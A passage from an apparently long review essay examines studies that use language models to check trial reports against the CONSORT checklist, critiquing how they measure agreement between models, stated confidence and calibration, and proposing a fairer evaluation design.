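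Researchers in other fields already make these checks. Before interpreting a trend, *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of changes in English grammar, tests whether the model's errors cluster in particular decades. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a model to count similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, corrects the count for a measured sensitivity of 0.871 and specificity of 0.968, and states the assumption that both stay constant. Other work now cites the uncorrected CONSORT figures. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, a paper on surgical abstracts, cites the 21,000-trial study for the claim that key items "remain frequently under-reported", without mentioning that a language model did the counting.

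### Three models and twenty trials

The level can change a lot with a different model. Tsybulnik and colleagues gave three models the same prompt and the same 20 immunology trials from 2015 and 2016. For each of the 37 sub-items, a model awarded one point, half a point or nothing. ChatGPT-4o gave the trials a mean score of 80.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 64.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 54.7%. The 26-point gap between the highest and lowest is nearly as large as the 30-point rise that Srinivasan and colleagues found over six decades.

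Agreement on individual items was modest. Weighted kappa, which counts a half-point difference as a smaller disagreement than a full point, was 0.49 between Claude and Gemini, 0.37 between ChatGPT and Gemini and 0.31 between ChatGPT and Claude. The intraclass correlation, a measure of how interchangeable the raters are, was 0.46 for a single model and 0.72 for the average of all three. The models agreed almost perfectly on background and objectives. They differed most on why the trial ended (item 14b), where the highest and lowest mean scores were 0.70 apart. The next largest differences were on how similar the treatments looked under blinding (11b) and on losses after randomisation (13b).

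Tsybulnik and colleagues suggest that the models differ in strictness when a report partly meets an item. The scoring rule could also explain some of the gap. An item that a model judged "not applicable" scored zero, the same as an omission. If a trial ran to its planned end, a model that considers item 14b satisfied awards a point and a model that considers it inapplicable awards none, even though both read the article the same way. The rule also distorts the finding that only ChatGPT put any of the 20 trials (five) above a 90% quality threshold, because a perfectly reported trial can score at most 89% if four items don't apply to it.

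Tsybulnik and colleagues acknowledge that, without human reference labels, nobody can tell which model was closest to the truth. The less careful October 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models for Detecting CONSORT Guideline Compliance*, used other versions of Gemini and Claude and got a pooled score of 68%. It argued that the match with earlier reports of 60–70% compliance "validates their accuracy", a claim the published version drops. The pooled score averaged 81%, 68% and 55%, and an average can be plausible even when none of the models judges the items well.

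Human labels would help, but they are somewhat uncertain too. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 41 trials of AI interventions, using the 11 items that CONSORT-AI adds to CONSORT. They scored the models against labels from a published review and then against labels they made themselves. The best model, a version of GPT-4, was 86.5% accurate by the review's labels and 81.6% by theirs. Kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.65. The paper defines "recall" as true positives divided by true and false positives, which is precision, so its results do not provide the sensitivity needed for a correction.

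### What agreement between models can show

Even if the three models had given the 20 trials the same score, that score could have been wrong. Agreement would be good evidence if their errors were independent, since three independent graders seldom make the same mistake, but language models often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a question wrong on one set of benchmarks, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. When the only options are "met" and "not met", two models that are both wrong always agree.

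Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors reduce the reliability of a panel of nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for equally accurate graders whose errors were independent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli calculates that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

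The closest evidence to compliance checking comes from Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*. Four models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, extracted 22 details of methods and reporting from 91 papers on AI in brain imaging. Unanimous answers matched the experts' exactly 85.8% of the time, or 95.3% allowing for differences in wording. When three of the four agreed, the exact match rate fell to 52.7%. Agreement was therefore informative, but least so on the details that took the most interpretation, where a checker needs it most. Unanimous answers on those details matched in only 8 of 21 cases. Sanlier and colleagues left out the eight cases in which all four models answered "not reported", so their results don't show whether models that agree on an omission are right about it.

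A model's agreement with itself is no better evidence that it is right. Srinivasan and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini three times on their test articles "to ensure robustness" and got identical results, which shows only that its answers, including any errors, are repeatable. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions. At least 80% of the answers agreed on 77% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions.

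Disagreement is more informative, and it reveals errors even without a reference label. If one model labels an item "met" and another labels it "not met", at least one of them is wrong. ChatGPT's mean score for the 20 immunology trials was 80.8% and Claude's was 54.7%, so whatever the true mean under that scoring rule, at least one of the two is off by at least 13 points. Running a second model on a few hundred of the 21,041 articles would have given Srinivasan and colleagues a similar minimum for the error in their own rates, and a list of the items that most needed a human reader.

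## Models' stated confidence when checking trial reports against CONSORT

Running a second model over the same articles shows where the two models disagree, but it doubles the work and misses every error they share. A model's stated confidence could flag likely errors with less work, if it were lower for the verdicts most likely to be wrong. In October 2025, Jeon and Lee collected stated confidence from two models that were searching trial reports for CONSORT items. Average confidence was above 80%, while average performance was below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that evaluation centred on accuracy is inadequate for clinical research compliance. That may well be true, but much of the gap probably comes from how they set up the task and measured performance.

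### Why accuracy might not be enough

Jeon and Lee object that almost every study in the field only compares a model's output with a gold standard. Such a score doesn't show how the model reached its answer, so it can miss systematic faults such as matching strings without regard to context. It also leaves out the judgment that experts often need to interpret a guideline.

Their main point is that the question in clinical settings is "How well does the AI know when it is likely to be correct?" They distinguish "statistical competence", accuracy at recognising patterns, from "epistemic competence", accurate assessment of the limits of one's own knowledge. They argue that current training optimises the first and largely ignores the second, so a model can do well on benchmarks while its confidence is worthless. They infer that an overconfident model with moderate scores is riskier than a less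 accurate one that estimates its uncertainty reliably.

Accuracy is measured on a test set with known answers, but an editor who runs the same model on a new manuscript gets 37 verdicts and no answers to check them against. At 80% accuracy, about seven of those verdicts are wrong, and the editor can't tell from the accuracy score which seven. To catch errors without rechecking all 37, the editor needs information about each verdict, which has to come from the model's stated confidence or the passages it cites. Uniformly high confidence is worse than none because it discourages the editor from rechecking.

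None of this depends on an experiment, but one can show whether current models have this fault and whether their accuracy scores fail to reflect it.

### The experiment

Jeon and Lee used CONSORT-TM, the same 50 trial reports with expert-marked sentences that Srinivasan and colleagues used to choose their grader. Jeon and Lee kept only the 572 combinations of paper and item for which the experts had found relevant text. For each one, they gave a model the first 10,000 characters of the article and had it extract the sentences that report the item.

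The study compared Gemma-3-27B, a general-purpose model from Google, with MedGemma-27B, a version that Google trained further on medical text. The two have the same architecture and size, so any difference in their results should come from the medical training. Both are open models that were small even by 2025 standards, so the results are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

Each model received three types of prompt. The zero-shot prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but gave no examples, the role-playing prompt cast the model as an expert auditor, and the few-shot prompt gave worked examples for specific items. Each answer came with several self-reported numbers, including the model's confidence, its uncertainty and how much it had relied on keywords.

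Jeon and Lee measured "performance" as the overlap between the model's sentences and the experts'. They used Sentence-BERT, which turns sentences into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, and counted sentences as a match only if their similarity met a strict threshold. They calculated an F1 score from the matches. This score measures shared text, unlike the F1 scores in RCTBench, which are for "compliant" and "non-compliant" verdicts.

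| | Gemma-3-27B | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 83.9% | 83.1% |
| Mean F1 | 0.062 | 0.089 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.777 | 0.742 |
| Spearman correlation of confidence with F1 | 0.181 | 0.077 |

Spearman correlation compares rankings. It is 1 if answers with higher confidence always have higher F1, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

Jeon and Lee read these figures as severe overconfidence in both models. MedGemma had the higher F1 but the weaker link between confidence and performance. They see this as a dilemma because the specialised model's skill makes it attractive to deploy, but "its poor calibration makes it potentially more dangerous". The figures come from the preprint as revised on 26 October 2025, and the criticisms that follow apply to that version. Jeon and Lee have since posted a third version.

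### An ECE that repeats the F1

Confidence exceeds performance in every bin here, so all the gaps averaged in the ECE have the same sign, and the ECE equals mean confidence minus mean performance. This gives 0.839 − 0.062 = 0.777 for Gemma and 0.831 − 0.089 = 0.742 for MedGemma, which match the reported ECEs to three decimal places.

The ECEs therefore contain no information beyond the two averages. Gemma's ECE would have been the same if every answer had had a confidence of exactly 83.9%. Mean confidence was almost equal in the two models, so most of the difference between their ECEs (0.027 of 0.035) comes from the difference in F1.

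Jeon and Lee were aware that low scores on a hard task could make any model look badly calibrated. They devised a second measure, the Relative Calibration Error (RCE), which rescales performance to the range that each model achieves before comparing it with confidence. Take an invented model whose F1 scores run from 0 to 0.40, and suppose that the rescaling turns its worst score into 0 and its best into 1:

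1. The model gives an answer at 90% confidence, and the answer has an F1 of 0.36.
2. On the original scale, the gap is 0.90 − 0.36 = 0.54.
3. After rescaling, the F1 becomes 0.36 ÷ 0.40 = 0.90.
4. The gap is now 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.
5. Averaging such gaps over bins of confidence, as for ECE, gives the relative error.

The example shows only the principle, because Jeon and Lee's printed formula differs from their printed code. The code also drops every answer given at exactly 100% confidence, where overconfidence does the most harm. This cannot have affected the published ECEs much, since they match the averages over all answers, but it may have affected the RCE values, which are shown by prompt in a chart and not in the tables.

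Rescaling makes it easier to compare models of different ability, but good calibration then no longer means that a model's confidence matches the quality of its answers. In the example, an answer with an F1 of 0.36 counts as almost perfect because the model never does much better. A user who saw "90%" next to that answer would still be misled. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) had already described *rank-calibration*, a cleaner idea for graded answers. It requires only that lower uncertainty go with higher average quality, so the confidence number doesn't have to be treated as a probability. The Rank-Calibration Error (also abbreviated RCE) measures the distance from that ideal.

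Jeon and Lee also report comparing confidence and F1 after converting both to percentile ranks. The average gap between the ranks was zero for both models, as it must be when both rankings cover the same answers. The standard deviations of this gap, 28.2% and 32.6%, match those of the raw gap between confidence and F1, 0.282 and 0.326. Converting to ranks is very unlikely to leave both figures unchanged to three digits, so the analysis may only have subtracted the average from the raw gap.

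### Confidence in what?

A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain can be checked because it either rains or it doesn't. Confidence has to refer to an event. Jeon and Lee define theirs as "decision confidence", but an answer in their test contained several things that a model could be sure of:

| Event that the confidence might refer to | How often it was true | A mean confidence of 83–84% is then |
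|---|---|---|
| The article contains text on this item | All 572 selected pairs | About 16 points too low |
| At least one extracted sentence supports the item | Not reported | Unknown |
| The extracted sentences match the experts' full set | Mean overlap of 0.062 and 0.089 | 74 to 78 points too high |

If the models took the question to be whether the article covers the item, they were underconfident on average. Jeon and Lee assume the event in the last row, but even there confidence and F1 are only loosely comparable, because F1 measures degree of overlap. An F1 of 0.4 does not mean a decision had a 40% chance of being right.

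The choice matters because a good answer can have a very low F1. *SPIRIT-CONSORT-TM* (Jiang, Vorland and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger set of 200 annotated protocols and trial reports, in which the intervention description takes up about 20 sentences per article. A model that extracts only one of those 20 sentences has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.05 and an F1 of 0.095. That F1 is a little above MedGemma's average, yet an editor checking whether the article describes the intervention would have the answer and a passage to support it. Most items take up only a few sentences, so this cannot explain all of the low scores.

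Jeon and Lee could have used a fairer score for their 50 reports. In *Text classification models for assessing the completeness of randomized controlled trial publications*, Jiang, Lan and colleagues (2024) count an item as correctly found if at least one of the sentences the model picks is one the experts marked. They consider this rule the most useful in practice. Their best model, a small one trained for the task, had an F1 of 0.71 when they scored every sentence and 0.90 under the one-sentence rule.

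Even experts don't fully agree on which sentences belong to an item. In the larger set, chance-corrected agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.57 to 0.66 on individual sentences and 0.68 to 0.77 on whether an article reported the item at all. Under Jeon and Lee's method, a careful human annotator who was rightly 95% sure that an item was present would probably have looked overconfident too.

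Some evidence suggests that stated confidence is more informative when it applies to a verdict. GPT-4o-mini, the grader that Srinivasan and colleagues used, was right on 92% of its high-confidence verdicts, compared with 81% of all its verdicts. The difference is modest, but the model's confidence did carry some information about its errors.

### Why the scores were so low

Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the whole article and the wording of the checklist items, and on ten of the 50 reports its sentence-level F1 was between 0.46 and 0.51, at least five times the averages of Gemma and MedGemma. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Jiang and colleagues pooled all sentences while Jeon and Lee averaged over pairs of paper and item, but a gap this large suggests a problem with the set-up.

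One likely cause is the 10,000-character limit. The 50 reports average 214 sentences. If those sentences are as long as the ones in the larger set, a typical report is roughly 27,000 characters long, and the models received little more than the first third. That would cover the abstract, the introduction and some of the methods. Of the 37 sub-items, 16 concern the results, the discussion or closing matters such as registration and funding. The abstract covers a few of these, but Jeon and Lee had cut off the sentences the models had to find for the rest. A model that correctly and confidently found nothing scored zero and counted as overconfident.

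The models may also not have known what they were looking for. Jeon and Lee print samples of the reasoning, which can be compared with the official wording given by Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010), in *CONSORT 2010 Statement*:

| Item | What the item covers | What the sample answers took it to cover |
|---|---|---|
| 3a | Trial design, including allocation ratio | Eligibility criteria (MedGemma); handling of missing data, or enrolment of participants (Gemma) |
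| 8b | Type of randomisation and any restriction, such as blocking | Sponsorship and help with medical writing (Gemma) |
| 12a | Statistical methods for comparing the groups | Changes to the methods after enrolment began (Gemma) |

The three different wrong meanings given for item 3a look like guesses from the item number. All the errors in the table come from the zero-shot and role-playing prompts. Under the few-shot prompt, which included examples, both models described item 3a correctly. Other sample answers mention an item "0" with the description "Unknown Item", so the prompts may have had a field for the item's wording that wasn't always filled in properly. The samples alone aren't enough to tell. But if the models had to recall the checklist's numbering from memory, the test measured an ability that editors don't need, since they can paste the checklist into the prompt.

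Guessing what an item means and then reporting high confidence would still be a fault, and a good checker would ask for the wording. The samples are mixed. Gemma reported an uncertainty of 60 when it misdescribed item 8b and 30 for item 12a, compared with 5 when it described item 3a correctly. But for the meaningless item "0", it reported only 10 and 15. Jeon and Lee chose these few examples to illustrate self-awareness, so they don't show how often the models signaled that they were guessing.

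It is also unclear which questions the averages cover. Two models answering questions on 572 pairs with three prompts should produce 3,432 answers. Jeon and Lee report 1,986 in their description of the dataset but 3,936, or 1,968 per model, in their results. The figure of 1,968 is probably correct, because their t-statistics are consistent with it, and 1,986 may be the same number with two digits swapped. But 1,968 answers from three prompts would require 656 pairs, 84 more than the study selected. Some of the extra pairs may be the "Unknown Item" cases, which the selection rule should have removed.

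The 572 is also puzzling, because the average report in CONSORT-TM covers 27.5 items, according to Jiang and colleagues, which makes about 1,375 pairs. Jeon and Lee also count 73 distinct items on a checklist that has 37. One sentence can address several items, so the dataset stores labels as lists, and Jeon and Lee may have counted each combination of labels as a separate item.

### The error that the test could not detect

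For compliance work, the selection of pairs is a bigger limitation than the low scores. Jeon and Lee kept only items for which experts had marked text, so that every question had a verifiable answer. The test therefore contained no omissions, and a model could have declared every item present without being wrong about whether any was present. The mistake that matters most to an editor, clearing an item that the report leaves out, could not occur. The models in RCTBench often made this mistake, but Jeon and Lee's results provide no evidence on whether models make it with high or low confidence.

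The experts who built CONSORT-TM marked the sentences that report each item. Jiang and colleagues call this "a first step toward assessing adherence" and leave to later work the much harder question of whether the reporting is adequate. A sentence can be about the randomisation without saying enough to satisfy item 8a. A compliance check therefore requires finding the relevant sentence and then judging whether it says enough. Jeon and Lee emphasise that judgment in their introduction, but their experiment doesn't test it.

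Jeon and Lee's claims about superficial compliance have even less support. They list behaviours such as overreliance on keywords and invented content, but give no counts of either. The main figures on keywords are the models' own estimates, which for MedGemma averaged 87 out of 100 under the few-shot prompt and 32 under the role-playing prompt. If a model's stated confidence can't be trusted, there is little reason to trust its account of its own method. They also scored reasoning quality from 0 to 2, but gave credit for item-specific key terms in the explanation, which a model can supply through superficial compliance alone.

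### Is the medical model more dangerous?

MedGemma is the better calibrated model by Jeon and Lee's main measure, with an ECE of 0.742 against 0.777. They also write in their results that its higher F1 "supports the selection" of MedGemma for clinical applications, as long as someone calibrates it first. Their claim in the discussion that MedGemma may be more dangerous depends only on the rank correlations, which measure discrimination rather than calibration.

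The correlations fit the other published figures. The standard deviations of confidence, F1 and the difference between the two imply a Pearson correlation of about 0.26 for Gemma and 0.07 for MedGemma. Gemma's confidence was somewhat more informative, but a rank correlation of 0.181 is still weak, and an editor could not rely on either model's confidence to choose which answers to recheck.

Jeon and Lee don't test whether the two correlations differ by more than chance, and the evidence that they do is suggestive at best. If all 1,968 answers per model were independent, the difference would be about 3.3 standard errors, but each question appears three times, once for each prompt. With 656 questions as the sample size, the difference falls to about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Questions about the same article are also related, which weakens the evidence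 further, though having both models answer the same questions may strengthen it.

Combining the prompts creates another difficulty, because they changed the two models' confidence in opposite directions:

| Prompt | Gemma, mean confidence | MedGemma, mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Zero-shot | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| Role-playing | 91.0% | 74.8% |

Jeon and Lee write that role-playing "universally" gave the highest calibration errors and that few-shot examples reduced them. This is plausible for Gemma but hard to reconcile with their numbers for MedGemma. Role-playing produced MedGemma's lowest confidence, 19 points below the few-shot prompt, so role-playing could have the highest calibration error only if its F1 was also at least 0.19 lower. Since MedGemma's F1 averaged 0.089 over the three prompts, it would need to be about 0.20 with few-shot examples and almost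 zero with role-playing. They report no such difference, and say that few-shot examples brought no clear gain in overlap with the experts.

Changing the prompt moved each model's average confidence by about 20 points, while performance, according to Jeon and Lee, hardly changed. This is the study's best evidence for its general thesis. If it is right, stated confidence was not a stable estimate of anything, and an editor who relied on it would be responding partly to the wording of the prompt. The confidence and uncertainty scores were also inconsistent with each other. With few-shot examples, Gemma's average confidence was 70 and its average uncertainty was 12, but in the ordinary sense of the words, a confidence of 70 implies an uncertainty of around 30.

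Jeon and Lee also describe the difference between the two models as an example of a known trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Two models can't establish a trade-off, particularly when the more accurate one has the lower ECE. They recommend combining language models with rule-based reasoning but didn't test such a system, so their results are not evidence for or against that recommendation.

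### A threshold that nobody has set

Jeon and Lee compare their ECEs with a limit of 0.15. They call it "the threshold for clinical acceptability" in one passage of the results, and the abstract refers to calibration error above "clinically relevant thresholds". Elsewhere they write that no accepted ECE threshold exists for clinical AI and that 0.15 is a heuristic taken from general work on machine learning. The more cautious statement is more reliable. The choice of threshold makes no difference to their result, because the ECEs are above 0.74, but a reader could easily mistake 0.15 for a standard that a compliance checker has to meet.

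A limit on expected calibration error (ECE) would be a poor standard. In RCTBench, He and colleagues labelled 69.7% of the items compliant. A program that marked every item compliant at 70% confidence would have an ECE of 0.003 on that set, yet miss all 847 omissions. A useful limit would have to specify an event and the decision that depends on it. For example, it could cap the share of items cleared at 95% confidence that turn out to be missing. That cap should be stricter for consent forms than for trial reports.

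### A better test of the claim

In Jeon and Lee's study, two small open models reported high confidence while doing badly on a text-matching task, and their confidence was only weakly related to their performance. This is a reason to measure models' confidence in compliance checking too. It is still unclear whether accuracy scores conceal dangerous overconfidence there, because Jeon and Lee did not measure how often the models' compliance verdicts were right.

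A proper test could use RCTBench, which includes items that are compliant, omitted or not applicable. Each model would receive the full article, including its tables, and the official wording of every item. For each item, it would give a probability for each of the three labels. The instructions would define the event being predicted, for example that two methodologists would settle on "compliant", so that it is clear what 90% refers to. The model would also cite a passage for each item it considers compliant, and the evaluators would score that evidence separately, accepting one correct sentence as enough.

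The analysis should report calibration and discrimination separately for each prompt and treat the 150 articles as the sampling units. It should include the program that always answers "compliant" with 70% confidence, so that readers don't mistake a low ECE for skill. A few human reviewers should also state their confidence on the same items, because otherwise there is no way to know how much of the overconfidence is specific to the models.

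The danger needs to be measured directly, for example by the share of omissions that a model marks as compliant with at least 90% confidence, since editors are least likely to recheck those. With 847 omissions, the margin of error on that share would be at most about 3.4 percentage points, or somewhat more after allowing for clustering by article. If Jeon and Lee's hypothesis is right, a specialised model can have higher overall accuracy than its general counterpart and still leave more of these confident misses. Showing that the pattern is not peculiar to Gemma and MedGemma would require testing several such pairs of models and finding the same result in most of them.

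## Whether more accurate models know better when they are wrong

Jeon and Lee tested two small models, Gemma and MedGemma, so a sceptic can object that the models' overconfidence is a temporary problem. On this view, calibration needs no separate test because it improves as models become more capable. A model that reasons better should also be better at detecting gaps in its reasoning, and high confidence is justified in a model that is nearly always right. If so, an editor could choose the most accurate checker and expect its confidence to be reliable too.

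Most of the evidence on this comes from medical examination questions, which are easy to score because they have agreed answers. Some of this evidence supports the objection.

### The evidence for the objection

Griot and colleagues argued in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that language models lack the metacognition (knowledge of what they know) that reliable medical reasoning requires. They used MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 questions that includes some whose right answer is missing from the options and some that have no knowable answer. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reran it on a small older model and a much stronger recent one:

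| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Mean confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

Much of the fall in ECE happened because accuracy rose towards confidence that was already high. If GPT-5.5 had stated 79.7% confidence on every question, its ECE would have been 0.052, slightly better than the 0.062 it achieved. The rise in AUROC can't be explained this way, since constant confidence always gives an AUROC of 0.5. GPT-5.5's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better, as the objection predicts. The model still failed to identify a third of the missing answers and 44% of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence on wrong answers remained high.

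Comparisons within model families support the same conclusion. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, where lower is better. Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 did better at its standard and high reasoning settings (0.117 and 0.121) than at its low one (0.141). Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent, scored 0.367, about twice the 0.1875 that a random guesser gets by stating 25% every time. The paper's headline finding that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated is weak, because that model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, tied for the best Brier score at 0.103.

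A Brier score also improves with accuracy alone. Someone who gives every answer a confidence equal to their overall accuracy scores accuracy × (1 − accuracy), so a fair test of self-knowledge is how far a score falls below that baseline. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 82.7% accurate, which gives a baseline of 0.143, and it scored 28% lower, at about 0.10. A human volunteer who took the same test, with internet access and a minute per question, was only 70.5% accurate, which gives a baseline of 0.208, but scored 0.105, about half the baseline. The volunteer was wrong more often than Gemini but better at judging which answers were likely to be wrong. This is one person, and a quarter of the questions were unknowable by design, but the comparison shows that test-takers with similar Brier scores can differ greatly in self-knowledge.

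Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six models on 2,000 medical questions and found exceptions to the trend. GPT-5 was the most accurate (91.1%) and had a low ECE (0.063), but Gemini 2.5 came second on accuracy (90.4%) and fifth on ECE (0.094). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE (0.060), with 88.6% accuracy. The ECE gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 means little, because Boie and colleagues averaged the ECE over 20 specialties with only 100 questions each. On 100 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model that is 90% accurate would have an ECE of about 0.024 by chance, or more if its answers fell into several confidence bins.

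### Right on average, wrong about which answers

In an earlier study of older models, confidence carried far less information. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, took 655 licensing-examination questions from five specialties and had GPT-4 rephrase each one twice, for a total of 1,965. Twelve models answered them and divided 100% of confidence among the four options. Five of the twelve show the range:

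| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence when wrong | Confidence when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | 59.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | 53.6% | 59.5% |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 86.5% | 85.5% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 57.7% | 56.5% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | 76.4% | 74.4% |

Omar and colleagues emphasise that worse models were more confident, with a correlation of −0.40 and a P value of .001. That P value is consistent with treating 60 pairs of model and specialty as separate data points, but the pairs are not independent. If each of the 12 models is counted once, the correlation in their table is about −0.43 and the P value is about .17, so the pattern could be due to chance.

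Their second, more useful finding is that the models' confidence hardly differed between right and wrong answers. The abstract gives the difference as 0.6 to 5.4 points, but in the full table it ranges from 0.4 to 5.9, and four of the models were more confident when they were wrong.

A model can look well calibrated even when its confidence is little help in finding errors. Qwen2-72B's mean confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, but it was only two points more confident when right than when wrong. If its confidence values were roughly normally distributed, the published standard deviations imply an AUROC of about 0.53, barely above chance. The same calculation gives about 0.60 for GPT-4o.

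Training or a change of prompt can raise or lower a model's average confidence across all questions without giving it any new information about which answers are wrong. Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, requires information that differs from question to question. A model may assign the same confidence to a false claim it has learned about a drug as to a true one, and lowering all its confidence by ten points leaves the two equal. One experiment in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* used factual questions that nobody could look up. Most models' overall confidence was closer to their accuracy than people's was, but both models and people were close to chance at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

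The same table also partly supports the objection. Omar and colleagues saw no consistent relation between a model's size and the gap between its confidence in right and wrong answers, but the gap does grow with accuracy (a correlation of about 0.68 across the 12 models). The results for GPT-5.5 on MetaMedQA suggest that this trend has continued.

### Specialties and question types

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, looked at where a model's accuracy and its ability to recognize its own errors do not go together. They asked ten open models 1,810 clinical questions from eleven specialties, sorted into six types, such as diagnosis and treatment. Their main measure of uncertainty was semantic entropy, which is high when a model answers the same question ten times and its answers are spread across the options.

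The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the best discrimination overall, but its accuracy was among the lowest and its calibration among the worst. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was the most accurate model (about 89%) but was worse calibrated than Llama-3.1-70B (about 85%), though the difference was only borderline significant. Questions about procedures and operations were the hardest type. The biomedical model OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate on them but had the worst calibration and discrimination.

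The small model's result is less surprising given that AUROC compares each model's wrong answers with its own right ones, so the test differs from model to model. A weak model gets many questions wrong because it is guessing, and its answers vary when the question is repeated. A strong model makes few errors, but when it does, it is more likely to give the same wrong answer every time.

Good discrimination doesn't necessarily make up for poor accuracy, because a more accurate model makes fewer errors to begin with. Suppose an editor can recheck half of 1,000 answers. A model that is 51% accurate makes 490 errors, and if the editor uses its confidence to choose which answers to recheck and catches 80% of the errors, 98 remain. A model that is 85% accurate makes 150 errors, and about 75 remain even if the editor picks the answers at random.

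### When none of the options is right

A checker also has to recognise when it should not give a definite answer. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 17 models by replacing the right answer in medical questions with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". All three serve the same function, since every other option is wrong.

The wording of the safe answer made a large difference. On difficult cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose the safe answer about 50% of the time when that answer was "None of the Above", 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". The averages across all 17 models were in the same order. When Guo and colleagues offered "None of the Above" and "I don't know" together, models chose "I don't know" in 5% to 9% of cases, depending on the question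 set, and a wrong answer in 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

Guo and colleagues also report that merely adding "I don't know" can make models choose more wrong answers. Wrong answers rose by 10 to 30 points for some small models prompted to reason step by step. For GPT-5.2 without such reasoning, they rose by three points on the journal cases and fell by two on a set of licensing questions. Each set had 400 questions, so changes this small could easily be due to chance.

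Their argument against the sceptic relies on what they call the humility deficit, which is a model's accuracy when the right answer is present minus its rate of abstention when the answer is absent. The deficit grows with model size, and they conclude that scaling does not fix reliability. But a model that picks at random among four options scores 25% on both and has a deficit of zero, so a model can do well on this measure by knowing nothing. As a model learns medicine, its deficit can widen even while its abstention improves. They also write that GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate of any model, but their own results show a lower rate for GPT-4o, which abstained only 30% of the time on the same journal cases. A fairer reading is that abstention improves with capability in some comparisons, but more slowly than accuracy, and that it depends heavily on what the prompt calls abstaining.

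### Three ways of obtaining confidence

How reliable a model's confidence appears also depends on how the evaluator measures it. Asking for a number is the simplest method and works with any model, but the number depends partly on how the request is worded. When Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, added a warning that the model had been "consistently overconfident" in the past, calibration improved in both older and newer models, while accuracy barely changed. Models also use the scale differently, as Boie and colleagues point out, so 90% from one model may indicate no more confidence than 80% from another.

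An evaluator can also estimate a model's confidence from token probabilities, without asking the model for it. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) it might write next, and the evaluator can average or multiply these over the answer. The result measures how predictable the wording is, which is only indirectly related to whether the claim is true. If a correct verdict can be worded in many ways, each wording gets a small share of the probability. Evaluators also cannot always get these probabilities. According to Hsiao, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, Anthropic has never offered them for Claude, and OpenAI provides them only in some configurations of its newer models.

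The third method, used in semantic entropy, is to ask several times and see how far the answers agree. Testoni and Calixto compared it with token probabilities on two reasoning models. They also tried a cheaper measure, which predicts errors from the length of the model's reasoning, the questions it poses to itself and how often it writes "Wait". On the six common specialties they found:

| Method | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-70B | AUROC, s1.1-32B | ECE, DeepSeek-R1-70B | ECE, s1.1-32B |
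|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.661 | 0.735 | 0.168 | 0.159 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.097 | 0.128 |
| Features of the reasoning | 0.793 | 0.769 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.837 | 0.861 | 0.051 | 0.065 |

Semantic entropy was best at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, but it requires ten answers per question. The reasoning features gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), probably because Testoni and Calixto fitted them to labelled answers from the same question sets. An office using them would need its own labelled examples. Agreement across samples cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, as Ding's analysis of GPT-4.1 showed.

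### Newer models and remembered outcomes

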